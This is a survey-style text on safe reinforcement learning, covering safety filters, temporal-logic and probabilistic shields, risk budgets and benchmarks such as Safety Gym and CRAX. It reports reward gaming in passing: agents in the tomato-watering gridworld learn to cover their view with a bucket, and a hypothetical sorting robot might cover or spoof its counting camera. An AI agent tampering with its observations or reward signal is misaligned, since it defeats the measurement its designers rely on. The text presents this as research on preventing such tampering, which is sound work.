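that is, when the proposal adds more than $\eta$ to the risk of using the backup policy at once. If failure is already certain whatever the agent does, the difference is zero and the filter leaves the agent alone. A rule based on the total risk would keep intervening to no effect.

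SAILR also changes what the agent learns from an intervention. In the training data, the episode ends there with a reward of −1, so the best policy avoids actions that would trigger the filter, and the designers can eventually remove the filter. Wagener and colleagues prove that the finished policy's risk is at most

$$\bar Q(d_0,\mu) + \frac{\sigma + \eta}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon,$$

where the first term is the estimated risk of the backup policy from the start, $\sigma$ allows for errors in the estimate, and $\varepsilon$ is how far the policy falls short of the best one in the modified problem. The threshold has to be tiny for this to be useful. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the middle term is at least 1, and no probability exceeds 1 anyway.

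In experiments with a simulated running robot, SAILR caused orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than methods based on constrained MDPs. One version with a crude intervention rule caused none, but its policy was consistently unsafe without the filter. An absence of violations during training therefore doesn't show that the agent has learned to be safe. In the main experiments, Wagener and colleagues replaced the 0-or-1 cost with a smoother one based on the distance to the unsafe states, which made the filter intervene earlier.

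### Learning the dynamics behind a filter

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) combines the backup policy with a model that the agent learns as it acts. The model uses Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that attach an uncertainty to each prediction. Before each action, the filter predicts where the system would go if it took the proposed action and then followed the backup policy for up to $N$ steps. Each prediction is an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability. The filter permits the action only if every ellipsoid lies inside the safe set and the last one lies inside an invariant set, a region that the system never leaves under the backup policy.

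If each check is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon_t$, the chance of any failure in an episode is at most the sum of the $\epsilon_t$. A tolerance of 0.0001 per step over 1,000 steps therefore gives at least a 90% chance of a safe episode. The guarantee also assumes smooth dynamics, well-calibrated uncertainties and a roughly Gaussian distribution of possible states.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on ten simulated tasks with five runs each. By the end of training it was safe in every evaluation, and in seven tasks it earned the highest or joint-highest return among the methods that were always safe. On one obstacle course it scored 22.9, while a Lagrangian method scored 34.2 but was never safe. Some violations occurred at the beginning of training, when the models were not yet calibrated.

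On the hardest task, a one-legged robot that should hop forward, the filter intervened at every step because the invariant set was too small for the agent to do anything. The robot collected the full 1,000 points for staying upright, but the backup controller earned all of them. The dynamics also aren't entirely unknown in this method, since computing the backup controller and its invariant set requires a model. For the hopping robot, these came from the simulator itself.

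The filters differ most in what the designers must have before training starts:

| Filter | What it checks | What the designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Safety layer | The next value of a measured quantity | A quantity that responds smoothly to actions, a limit with slack, logged steps |
| Control barrier function | How fast the safety margin shrinks | Equations of motion, a suitable smooth function $h$ |
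| Predictive filter | Whether a safe plan exists | A model with small errors, a safe region and a controller for it |
| SAILR | Risk added relative to a backup policy | The set of unsafe states, a backup policy that is safe from the start, an estimate of its risk |
| Recovery with Gaussian processes | Whether a backup controller can still recover | The safe set, a backup controller and its invariant set, smooth dynamics |

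### Keeping a hand off the camera

Suppose the designers of the sorting robot notice the danger that it could cover its counting camera. They install a sensor that reads 0 when the lens is clear and 1 when the robot's hand covers it, and they train a safety layer on this signal.

Let $a$, between −1 and 1, be the movement of the hand towards the lens, and suppose the hand covers the lens if $a$ is greater than $u$. The value of $u$ depends on how far away the hand is. The signal starts at 0, so the model predicts $g\,a$, a straight line through zero, although the true signal jumps from 0 to 1 at $u$. If the logged actions are spread evenly over the range, the least-squares slope is

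$$g = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a\,c(s')]}{\mathbb{E}[a^2]} = \frac{(1-u^2)/4}{1/3} = \tfrac34\,(1-u^2).$$

For $u = 0.8$, this is 0.27. The layer predicts a signal of 0.27 for the strongest movement, $a = 1$. This is below the limit of 0.5, so the layer lets the robot cover the lens.

A limit of 0.2 would fix this case, because the layer would cut the movement to 0.74. With the hand slightly further away, at $u = 0.95$, the slope falls to 0.07 and the layer again allows the strongest movement. Every positive limit fails in this way at some distance. A limit of exactly 0 works in theory, because it forbids any movement towards the lens when the hand is within reach, but a small error in $g$ could then block harmless movements or allow harmful ones.

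The distance between the hand and the lens is a far better signal. It changes smoothly as the hand moves, so a control barrier function could handle it just like the distance to the shelf. The designers should compute it from the arm's joint angles, because the robot can corrupt what the camera shows. But this protects the lens only from the hand. The robot might also park a tall parcel in front of the camera, switch off the lights, or send a command that replaces the image. Each of these needs its own signal, and the command involves no gradual change for a filter to detect, because a single message replaces the true image with a false one.

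When an agent chooses from a short list of actions, Dalal and colleagues suggest training a classifier on past data to remove the unsafe ones. This would suit the sorting robot, which has only three actions, but the data must include examples of camera-covering that someone has labelled as violations. A safety critic could instead learn from the robot's own attempts. But until the critic learned to block camera-covering, each attempt that got through would produce an observed reward of 10, which would train the agent to cover the camera.

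A filter that checks for a backup plan still needs a label. A robot with its hand over the lens can still stop, withdraw its hand and drive back to its dock, so the filter would approve the action unless the designers had placed "camera covered" outside the safe set. If they had, an accurate filter could block even the first attempt, whereas a Lagrangian method raises its penalty only after the robot has covered the camera. A filter built from a logical rule can use a true-or-false fact like this one directly, without a distance or a slope.

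## How does a shield enforce a rule written in temporal logic?

A shield's designers write the rule in a formal language. From this rule and a rough model of the environment, a program computes in advance which actions the shield will block in each situation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought this method to reinforcement learning. Its rules can refer to the order of events, as in "whenever the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds".

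### Rules about sequences of events

Such rules are usually written in linear temporal logic, or LTL. It starts from atomic propositions, which are statements such as "the valve is open" that are true or false at each step of a run. Besides *and*, *or* and *not*, it has four operators that refer to time.

| Formula | Read as | True at step $i$ if |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathbf{X}\,p$ | next $p$ | $p$ is true at step $i+1$ |
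| $\mathbf{G}\,p$ | always $p$ | $p$ is true at step $i$ and at every later step |
| $\mathbf{F}\,p$ | eventually $p$ | $p$ is true at step $i$ or at some later step |
| $p\,\mathbf{U}\,q$ | $p$ until $q$ | $q$ is true at step $i$ or some later step, and $p$ is true at every step from $i$ up to that one |

Designers can nest these operators. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry, with a valve that wears out if it switches too often. If one step lasts a second, the rule about opening the valve is

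$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{closed} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\text{open}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\,\text{open} \wedge \mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\,\text{open})\big).$$

If the valve is closed at any step and open at the next, it must also be open at the two steps after that.

Shields of this kind enforce safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a bad prefix, a finite opening stretch after which the rule can no longer be satisfied. For example, "the tank never overflows" is a safety property because a single overflow breaks it permanently. "Someone eventually inspects the tank" is not, because the inspection could always come later, but designers can often turn such a rule into a safety property by adding a deadline.

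Every safety property in LTL has a finite automaton that recognises its bad prefixes. The automaton changes state as it reads the facts about each step, and enters an error state as soon as a bad prefix is complete. For the valve, it needs to track only whether the valve has been open for one second, two seconds, or three or more. Closing the valve in either of the first two cases leads to the error state. The shield can therefore store the automaton's current state instead of the whole run.

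### From the rule to the shield

A rule defines what counts as a violation, but the shield's designers must also work out when a violation becomes unavoidable. Alshiekh and colleagues build the shield in six steps.

1. Translate the rule into an automaton.
2. Choose a labelling function $f$, which maps each full state of the world to a label that contains only the facts relevant to the rule. For the tank, these facts concern the water level.
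3. Build an abstraction, a finite model of how the labels can change after each action. It has no probabilities and can be coarse, but it must include everything the real environment might do. For the tank, it is enough that an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second and that between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out.
4. Combine the automaton and the abstraction into a safety game. One player chooses the agent's actions. The opponent chooses what the environment does, within the limits of the abstraction. The first player loses if the automaton ever enters its error state.
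5. Compute the winning region, which contains the positions from which the first player can avoid losing forever, whatever the opponent does. Start with every position in which the rule is unbroken. Remove any position in which each available action could lead out of the remaining set, and repeat until nothing more drops out.
6. Allow an action only if every position it could lead to lies in the winning region.

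The game for the tank has 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The level must stay below 100 litres, and once the valve opens, it must stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres if no water flows out.

### A robot near a ledge

Suppose a robot is $n$ cells from a ledge and its speed $v$ is 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. In each step it can change its speed by at most one, and then it moves towards the ledge at the new speed. It falls if $n$ drops below 0. The rule is $\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{fallen}$, and the labelling function keeps $n$ and $v$ and discards everything else, such as battery level.

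A robot that brakes as hard as it can from speed $v$ still travels $(v-1) + (v-2) + \dots + 0 = v(v-1)/2$ cells. It can therefore avoid the fall exactly when

$$n \ge \frac{v(v-1)}{2}.$$

This is the winning region, and step 5 gives the same answer. Step 5 removes the position with $n = 0$ and $v = 2$ in the first round, because the robot can slow down only to speed 1, which takes it over the ledge. Every other position has an action that leads to one of the remaining positions, so step 5 removes nothing else.

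Now take $n = 2$ and $v = 1$. If the robot accelerates to speed 2, it reaches $n = 0$ without falling, but on the next step it has to move at least one more cell and falls. The shield therefore forbids the acceleration now, two steps before the fall would happen. A filter that checked only the next position would allow the acceleration.

The shield for the whole problem fits in a small table of permitted next speeds:

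| Distance $n$ | Speed now 0 | Speed now 1 | Speed now 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none, the fall is unavoidable |
| 1 or 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 3 or more | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

A robot that starts in the winning region and obeys the table never reaches the entry marked "none".

### Before or after the agent

Designers can place the shield before or after the agent. If the shield comes before the agent, it gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from at each step. If it comes after, it checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if necessary. The second arrangement also works for an agent that has finished learning and whose policy doesn't account for the shield.

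When a shield replaces an action during training, the designers can penalise the rejected action or credit it with the reward that the substitute earned. Neither choice guarantees that the final policy avoids unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. In a grid world with a moving opponent, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path.

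They also tested shields on a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari game Seaquest. Each shield for the grid worlds, the car and the tank took at most two seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In most of the tasks the shielded agents also learned faster, partly because they wasted less time on mistakes.

### What the guarantee covers

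The guarantee concerns the sequence of labels and actions $(f(s_0), a_0), (f(s_1), a_1), \dots$ that the agent and environment produce together. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that this sequence satisfies the rule in every run, starting with the first step of training and regardless of the learning algorithm. They also proved that the shield always leaves at least one action available. The result requires that

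- the rule is a safety property,
- the environment behaves like an MDP, and the abstraction includes everything it can do,
- the run starts inside the winning region.

The shield is also minimally interfering. It blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction would then have a non-zero chance of breaking the rule, whatever the agent did afterwards. (For learning to converge, the agent generally has to observe the shield's internal state as well as the environment's.)

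If the environment does something that the abstraction excludes, the guarantee no longer holds at all. The construction counts this as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work in environments that match the abstraction. If a tank's valve lets in 3 litres a second, a rate the abstraction excludes, the shield could therefore stop restricting the agent's actions.

The guarantee also depends on $f$, because the proof is about labels. In Seaquest, the agent learned from the screen image, but Alshiekh and colleagues took the shield's inputs, such as the submarine's depth and oxygen, from the simulator's internal state, so the labels were very unlikely to be wrong. Outside a simulator, someone has to compute the labels from sensor data, and the shield can't enforce a rule such as "the camera is never covered" if the label for "covered" is false while the camera is covered.

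### Allowing a small risk

Suppose each attempt to slow the robot down fails with probability 0.1 and leaves its speed unchanged. The abstraction has no probabilities, so the opponent in the safety game can make every attempt fail. A moving robot might then never stop, so the winning region shrinks to the positions with speed 0. The shield therefore keeps the robot at rest forever, even a thousand cells from the ledge, where the risk of falling is negligible.

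Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a comparison of risks. Their method uses a model with probabilities to compute $\mathrm{val}(s,a)$, the lowest achievable probability of a violation if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows the action if

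$$\delta \cdot \mathrm{val}(s,a) \le \min_{a'} \mathrm{val}(s,a').$$

With $\delta = 1$, the shield allows only the safest action, and with $\delta = 0$ it allows every action. If the agent stops making progress, the designers can lower $\delta$ temporarily without recomputing the risks.

Jansen and colleagues tried this on Pac-Man, using a model of the ghosts' movement learned from observations in small mazes. They left the dots that Pac-Man collects out of the safety model, which reduced one maze from about $10^{50}$ states to $10^{12}$. They also looked only ten steps ahead, because errors in a learned model accumulate and because the chance of being caught *eventually* is often 1. Over 300 training episodes, the shield raised the win rate from 4% to 84% with one ghost and from 4% to 40% with two. With four ghosts in a large maze, the shield improved the agent's score, but the agent never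 won with or without it. In a simulated warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16% to 71%.

The drawback is that the shield no longer guarantees any particular level of safety. It evaluates each action as if the agent will be as careful as possible from then on, and it does the same again at the next step. For the robot with unreliable brakes, braking at speed 1 and distance $n$ leads to a fall only if the brakes fail $n+1$ times in a row, which has probability $0.1^{\,n+1}$. Keeping the same speed for one step before braking raises the risk tenfold, to $0.1^{\,n}$. A shield with $\delta = 0.05$ allows any action up to 20 times as risky as the safest one, so a robot that keeps its speed at distances 3, 2, 1 and 0 is never blocked and is certain to roll off the ledge.

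The same shield has the opposite fault when the robot is at rest. Standing still carries no risk, so any action with a positive risk fails the test and the robot can never start moving. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can break the rule with high probability. They considered assuming the worst about later choices instead, but a shield built on that assumption might leave the agent with no permitted actions, or too few to be useful.

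### Safety and freedom cannot both be complete

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) examined whether a better design could avoid this trade-off. An ideal shield would keep every agent's probability of a violation within the limit and never interfere with an agent that already respects the limit. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues does both when the limit is 0. Heck and colleagues proved that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can do both.

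To prove this, suppose the limit on the probability of an accident is 50%, and a fair coin sends the robot into aisle A or aisle B. In either aisle it can act safely or recklessly, and recklessness always causes an accident. An agent that is reckless only in A, or only in B, has an accident half the time, which is within the limit. A shield that leaves both of these agents alone has to allow recklessness in each aisle, so it also allows an agent that is reckless in both and always has an accident. Each run visits only one aisle, so the shield can't find out what the agent would have done in the other.

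Heck and colleagues therefore settled for a safe shield that would become unsafe if it permitted any additional policy. In the coin example, one such shield allows recklessness in A and forbids it in B, and another does the reverse. They approach such a shield gradually, either from logs of past behaviour or while the agent is running. In the second case, the shield blocks an unfamiliar choice the first time the agent proposes it, then allows it from the next episode onwards if the whole shield would still be safe. They proved that updating after every step, though quicker, can let unsafe policies through.

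The table below compares the shields on small simulated tasks. Each cell gives the probability of reaching a bad state, followed by the share of actions the shield allowed. The $\delta$-shield compares risks by their difference instead of their ratio.

| Task, agent and limit | No shield | Classical shield | $\delta$-shield | New running shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, greedy agent, 1% | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 1.0%, 79% |
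| Drone delivery, greedy agent, 20% | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% |
| Slippery corridor, random agent, 20% | 73.3% | 0%, 12% | 0%, 12% | 19.9%, 19% |

The $\delta$-shield tended either to do nothing or to behave like the classical shield. The new shield stayed within the limit in all three tasks, but it gave the agent much more freedom only in the drone task. Its guarantee assumes that the designers know every transition probability.

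### Giving the agent a risk budget

A different way round the problem is to make the agent declare how it will spend its risk. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attach a budget to every state, starting at the permitted probability of a violation, $p$. At each step, the agent proposes an action together with a budget for every state that might come next. The shield imposes two conditions:

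- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probability of each next state, is at most the current budget.
- No state receives a budget below $\beta(s)$, an upper estimate of the lowest risk achievable from that state.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that any policy obeying these conditions breaks the rule with probability at most $p$, both during and after training. As $\beta$ becomes more accurate, the best policy under the shield also approaches the best safe policy overall. This doesn't contradict the proof by Heck and colleagues, because their shields receive no declaration about the branches that a run doesn't visit. In the coin example, the agent has to declare a budget of 100% for aisle A and 0% for aisle B, the reverse, or something in between, so it can't claim 100% for both.

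The budget also fixes both faults in the ledge example. Suppose the robot is moving at speed 1 with $n = 3$ and a budget of 1%. It may keep its speed until $n = 1$, where the lowest achievable risk is exactly 1%. Keeping its speed for another step would take it to $n = 0$, where the lowest risk is 10%, so the shield makes it brake. A robot at rest two cells from the ledge may also set off, because it arrives at $n = 1$ with just enough budget to stop.

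The method requires the transition probabilities that matter for safety, but designers can ignore the rest of the environment. In tests with up to about 100,000 states and limits between 0.1% and 5%, the shielded agents stayed within the limit throughout training. They also earned much more reward than agents trained with constrained policy optimization or a Lagrangian method. The shielded agents sometimes learned more slowly than an unconstrained agent, especially when the quickest route to the goal ran across lava.

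### When the probabilities are unknown

Designers rarely have exact probabilities, and estimates can be dangerously wrong. If they test the robot's brakes 20 times, there is a 12% chance that they will see no failures, and a shield built on that result would treat the brakes as perfect.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a range for each probability instead of a single estimate. After 20 tests without a failure, a 95% interval of this kind for the probability of failure runs from 0 to about 17%. The shield applies the budget conditions under the worst probabilities inside the ranges. If the true probabilities all lie within their ranges, every policy that obeys the shield is safe in the real environment. The researchers chose the ranges so that, with 95% confidence, all of them contain the true probabilities.

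The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. With few or moderate numbers of samples, shields built from single estimates often missed the required level of safety, while the robust shields met it. With little data, the robust agents earned less reward, and in one version of Pac-Man the ranges were too wide to build a shield at all. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, too few to confirm a very small risk, so the proof is stronger evidence than the measurements.

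The designers must also know which transitions are possible, or the smallest probability of any possible transition. Without one of these, no number of samples can rule out an event that has never occurred. The samples come from a simulator, so violations during data collection harm nobody.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) collects the data during training. The method assumes the designers know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. As the agent explores, the method counts the outcomes of its actions, narrows the probability ranges and recomputes the shield.

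A shield that starts out too cautious can block actions whose outcomes would show that they are safe. If an action's risk is estimated at between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield assumes 30% and blocks the action, so the agent gathers no more data about it. An optimistic shield assumes 10% and allows the action, which yields data but may lead to violations. Brorholt and colleagues compare both kinds. Their shield looks a fixed number of steps ahead and ignores risk the agent has already taken, so the total risk over an episode can still exceed the limit. If no action is safe enough, the shield allows the actions whose risk is closest to that of the safest one.

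The ProSh algorithm needs no model of the environment at all. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, keep the risk budget but use a learned critic to estimate the lowest cost achievable after each action. When a proposed policy would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in just enough of the action that the critic rates safest. The expected discounted cost then stays below

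$$x_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $x_0$ is the starting budget, $\gamma$ is the discount factor for costs and $\Delta$ is the critic's largest error. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.05 adds 10 to the bound, so the guarantee means little until the critic is very accurate. ProSh also limits an expected cost, as a constrained MDP does, and not the probability of breaking a rule. The proof that it can find the best safe policy covers only deterministic environments.

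In practice, ProSh did better than the bound implies. On two simulated running tasks with a cost limit of 10, it never exceeded the limit during training. On two tasks that involved circling inside a boundary, it stayed within the limit after a short initial period. Steering a robot past hazards to a goal was harder. With a simple robot, the average cost stayed below the limit of 5, with occasional small violations, and the only consistently safe alternative earned almost no reward.

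### Rules that temporal logic cannot express

LTL cannot express some simple rules, such as one that makes a robot stand still on every second step but leaves it free on the steps between. This rule requires tracking whether a step is odd or even, which LTL cannot do but a finite automaton can, by alternating between two states. Regular safety properties are the rules whose bad prefixes a finite automaton can recognise. They include every safety property in LTL, as well as rules like this one.

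In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) enforce regular safety properties by combining each state of the environment with the current state of the automaton. The agent breaks the rule if it reaches a combined state marked unsafe. They train one policy for the task and a backup policy that minimises the probability of ever reaching such a state. As in their Gaussian process filter, the shield allows an action only if switching to the backup policy afterwards would be safe enough.

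RECREG has three modes. If the designers know the exact transition probabilities, it guarantees safety from the start of training, provided that the backup policy is safe enough in every initial state. Otherwise, it can either estimate a model from data, with a statistical guarantee, or learn the risk directly, with a proof that the estimates eventually converge. The designers supply the labelling function and the automaton in all three modes.

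## What do Safety Gym and other safety benchmarks test?

Researchers often test their constrained algorithms, filters and shields on tasks they choose themselves, which makes the results hard to compare. Ray and colleagues at OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019 to give the field a common test. It is a set of simulated robot tasks in which the simulator supplies a cost alongside the reward.

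### Three robots and five kinds of hazard

The simplest robot, Point, has one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two wheels that it must coordinate to steer, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each. Every robot has three tasks: reaching a series of goal positions, pressing the highlighted button among several, and pushing a box to a series of goals. Each of the nine combinations of robot and task comes in versions with no dangers, some dangers and many dangers, so 18 environments have constraints.

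Five kinds of object can incur a cost:

- hazards, which are circles on the floor that the robot must not enter,
- vases, which it must not touch or move,
- pillars, which are fixed obstacles,
- buttons other than the highlighted one,
- gremlins, which are moving objects that it must keep away from.

After each action, the simulator returns an observation, a reward and a separate cost, which is 1 if the robot is doing anything unsafe at that step and 0 otherwise. The simulator rearranges the objects at the start of every episode, so the robot can't memorise one safe route.

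An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the limit on the expected cost at $d = 25$. A robot can therefore stay within the limit while spending, on average, 2.5% of its time inside a hazard or touching a vase.

### The scores of 2019

Ray and colleagues measure three things throughout training:

1. the average total reward per episode,
2. the average total cost per episode,
3. the cost rate, which is the total cost since training began divided by the number of steps.

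The cost rate measures safe exploration because it counts every unsafe step the robot took while learning. If it is at most 0.025, the average cost per training episode was within the limit. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that an agent whose cost varies widely can have the same cost rate as one whose cost is steady.

To average over environments, they divide each score by that of PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that ignores the cost. For violations, they compare only the excess over the limit:

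$$\text{violation} = \frac{\max(0,\ J_c - d)}{J_c^{\text{PPO}} - d}.$$

If PPO incurs a cost of 125 per episode, an agent with a cost of 31 has a violation score of $6/100 = 0.06$. These were the averages over the 18 environments, with three training runs in each:

| Score | PPO | TRPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.0 | 1.094 | 0.784 | 0.24 | 0.331 |
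| Violation | 1.0 | 1.132 | 0.593 | 0.026 | 0.018 |
| Cost rate | 1.0 | 1.004 | 0.646 | 0.245 | 0.265 |

TRPO (trust region policy optimization) is another standard algorithm that doesn't account for cost, and the Lagrangian versions add an adjustable penalty for it. PPO-Lagrangian removed 97% of PPO's excess cost but earned 76% less reward. CPO earned far more reward than PPO-Lagrangian but removed less than half of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the limit below any agent that meets it, so CPO's higher reward doesn't make up for exceeding the limit.

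In 2019, meeting the safety constraint clearly meant giving up a lot of reward, but the constraint itself explains only part of the loss. Without constraints, Doggo learned to walk and scored well. With them, PPO-Lagrangian got no reward on the Doggo tasks and TRPO-Lagrangian got 5% of PPO's reward, although both almost met the limit. A robot can also meet the limit without ever learning the task. The averages therefore reflect both the reward any safe robot would have to give up and the reward these algorithms failed to find.

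### Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe

Safety Gym depended on software whose developers stopped updating it after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt Safety Gym on current software and added more robots, tasks that rely on camera images, tasks for several agents, and robotic hands with limits on their finger joints. The paper tested 16 algorithms in 54 environments.

The new velocity tasks reward a robot for running forward and add a cost when it exceeds a speed limit. On these tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had 98% less cost than PPO and 45% less reward. The button tasks were much harder, and PPO-Lagrangian earned between −1% and 22% of PPO's reward on them, depending on the robot. It also exceeded the cost limit in 6 of the 20 single-robot navigation tasks in the results table, so the 2019 finding that the Lagrangian method nearly met the limit did not carry over to every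 task.

*OmniSafe* (2023) is a software framework for training and comparing safe reinforcement learning algorithms, with interchangeable components and support for distributed computing. It provides reference versions of existing methods, so researchers don't have to write their own. For example, in *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) used OmniSafe's version of PPO-Lagrangian to check that a task in their benchmark behaved like the Safety-Gymnasium original.

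### Recent results

Newer algorithms can stay well below the limit and still earn a high reward. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) addresses the swings of Lagrangian methods described earlier. During training, its algorithm checks whether the predicted future cost of the policy's action exceeds the limit. If so, it samples nearby actions, finds one with a lower predicted violation, and pulls the policy towards it. The strength of this pull doesn't decline when the policy becomes safe, so it returns at full strength if the policy becomes unsafe again.

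Two versions of the method kept the average cost below the limit of 25 on all eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks tested. The table shows results on two of those tasks for the version built on SAC (soft actor-critic), an algorithm that reuses stored experience. Each cell gives the average reward, then the average cost.

| Algorithm | Point robot, goal task | Two-legged walker, speed limit |
|---|---|---|
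| CPO | 7.1, 19.4 | 1,520, 44.9 |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 20.6, 21.3 | 921, 27.1 |
| SAC with PID control | 26.2, 26.5 | 1,608, 17.1 |
| SAC with SGPC | 25.6, 12.6 | 2,831, 1.5 |

CPO might have done better with more training, since its curves were still rising on several tasks. The new method's lead over the other SAC versions is harder to attribute to training time, because they all trained for equally long.

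Some episodes can be unsafe even when the average cost is low. On the goal task, the cost of SAC with SGPC had a standard deviation of 16.7. If every episode had cost between 0 and 25 with a mean of 12.6, the standard deviation could have been at most 12.5, so some episodes must have exceeded the limit of 25. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Score Matching*, criticise limits on average cost for this reason and require safety at every step instead. Their policy had the lowest cost of the methods compared on two velocity tasks, with competitive reward. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports near-zero costs on velocity tasks, even with an added disturbance that pushes the robot towards violations.

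*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports zero violations on some tasks with the Car robot. Its filter allowed an action only if a fallback policy could then bring the car to a known safe state in time. This worked because the designers knew that a stationary car was safe in those tasks. That assumption would fail in tasks with gremlins, which are moving obstacles that can hit a parked car.

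Scores from different papers aren't always directly comparable. For example, *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) made the simulator's time step in the navigation tasks 2.5 times longer than in the standard version, as two earlier papers had done.

Tomilin and colleagues examined how reliable such rankings are. Their benchmark, CRAX, runs on graphics processors and simulates up to 180 times as many steps per second as Safety-Gymnasium, so they could train each algorithm 20 times on every easy task. The margin of error averaged about 40% of the score with three runs and 22% with five. Rankings also changed with tuning. On a box-pushing task, changing one ordinary PPO setting raised the reward of three algorithms from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of another algorithm that had outscored them.

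Tomilin and colleagues tested seven safe algorithms, and none was best overall. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit in 23 of 24 combinations of task and difficulty, but had the highest reward among the safe algorithms in only two. P3O, which gradually increases a penalty for violations, had the highest reward among them in eight and met the limit in 17. They also compared how much four of the algorithms violated the limit during training on the easy tasks. Of the tasks where any of the four broke the limit, P3O was the worst on all but one. A table of final scores would not show these violations during training, which safe exploration is supposed to prevent.

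Agents can also comply with safety constraints while losing little reward. In one episode of the easy goal task, CRPO, an algorithm that switches between raising reward and reducing constraint violations, reached 31 goals while avoiding most of the hazards. PPO, which drove straight through the hazards, reached 33.

### A score that the agent never sees

All of these benchmarks give the agent a reward and a cost, then use the same two signals to evaluate it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) instead presents a suite, built at DeepMind, that separates observed reward from true reward. In each of its small worlds, which are at most 10 by 10 cells, the agent learns from the observed reward, while a performance function hidden from the agent measures what the designers want.

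In the island navigation world, a robot that isn't waterproof has to reach a goal without stepping into the surrounding water. Besides the reward, it observes its distance to the nearest water cell, which should stay above zero even while it is learning. If it enters the water, it breaks and the episode ends.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in this world. A2C learns from what its current policy does, while Rainbow also learns from stored experience. Both learned to reach the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times during training. Neither could use the distance signal as a constraint, so the result isn't evidence against existing safe exploration methods.

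The tomato watering world tests observation tampering. The agent waters plants by walking over them, and each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The observed reward is the number of plants that look watered. One cell contains a bucket, and while the agent has it over its head, every plant looks watered. The hidden performance function counts only the plants that are actually watered.

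Suppose a diligent agent returns to each plant every 20 steps. A plant is then watered for a fraction

$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=0}^{19} 0.97^i \approx 0.76$$

of the time, so the agent earns 76% of the largest possible reward. With the bucket on its head it earns 100%, while the plants dry out. After 100 steps, the length of an episode, fewer than 5% of the plants that were wet at the start would still be wet. A2C and Rainbow both learned to use the bucket. They earned a high observed reward and scored poorly on the performance function.

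Leike and colleagues argue that a safe agent should follow the spirit of its objective even when designers misspecify the reward, which they expect to happen in practice. They acknowledge the objection that the agent did what it was rewarded for, and ask how it could know that the bucket only changes what it sees and isn't a clever solution like switching on a sprinkler.

The suite files the two worlds under different headings. Island navigation is a *robustness* problem, because the reward and the performance function are identical and the difficulty lies in earning the reward safely. Tomato watering is a *specification* problem, because the two functions differ. (The suite groups it with a small version of the boat race, which is gaming and not tampering.)

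The headings matter because learning to earn more reward reduces one problem and worsens the other. As the agent improves, it learns to avoid the water on the island, because a broken robot never reaches the goal, but it learns to use the bucket among the tomatoes. Leike and colleagues conclude that specification problems should probably take priority in safety research, since a faulty reward gives the agent no incentive to correct it.

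### What a good Safety Gym score is evidence of

A good Safety Gym score is evidence that an algorithm can learn to respect a correct cost signal in layouts it hasn't seen before, without giving up too much reward. If the cost rate is also low, the algorithm learned this with few unsafe steps during training. This is an achievement because the robot has to work out which movements cause collisions and how to do its task without them.

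But the score gives little information about dangers that the designers left out of the cost. *SB-TRPO* (2025) lists the violations in its Safety-Gymnasium tasks as touching or displacing hazards, leaving a safe region and exceeding a speed limit. The costs in CRAX concern hazards, boundaries, speed, height and contact with the floor. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their suite doesn't cover every kind of constraint, and give safety in human-AI collaboration as an example.

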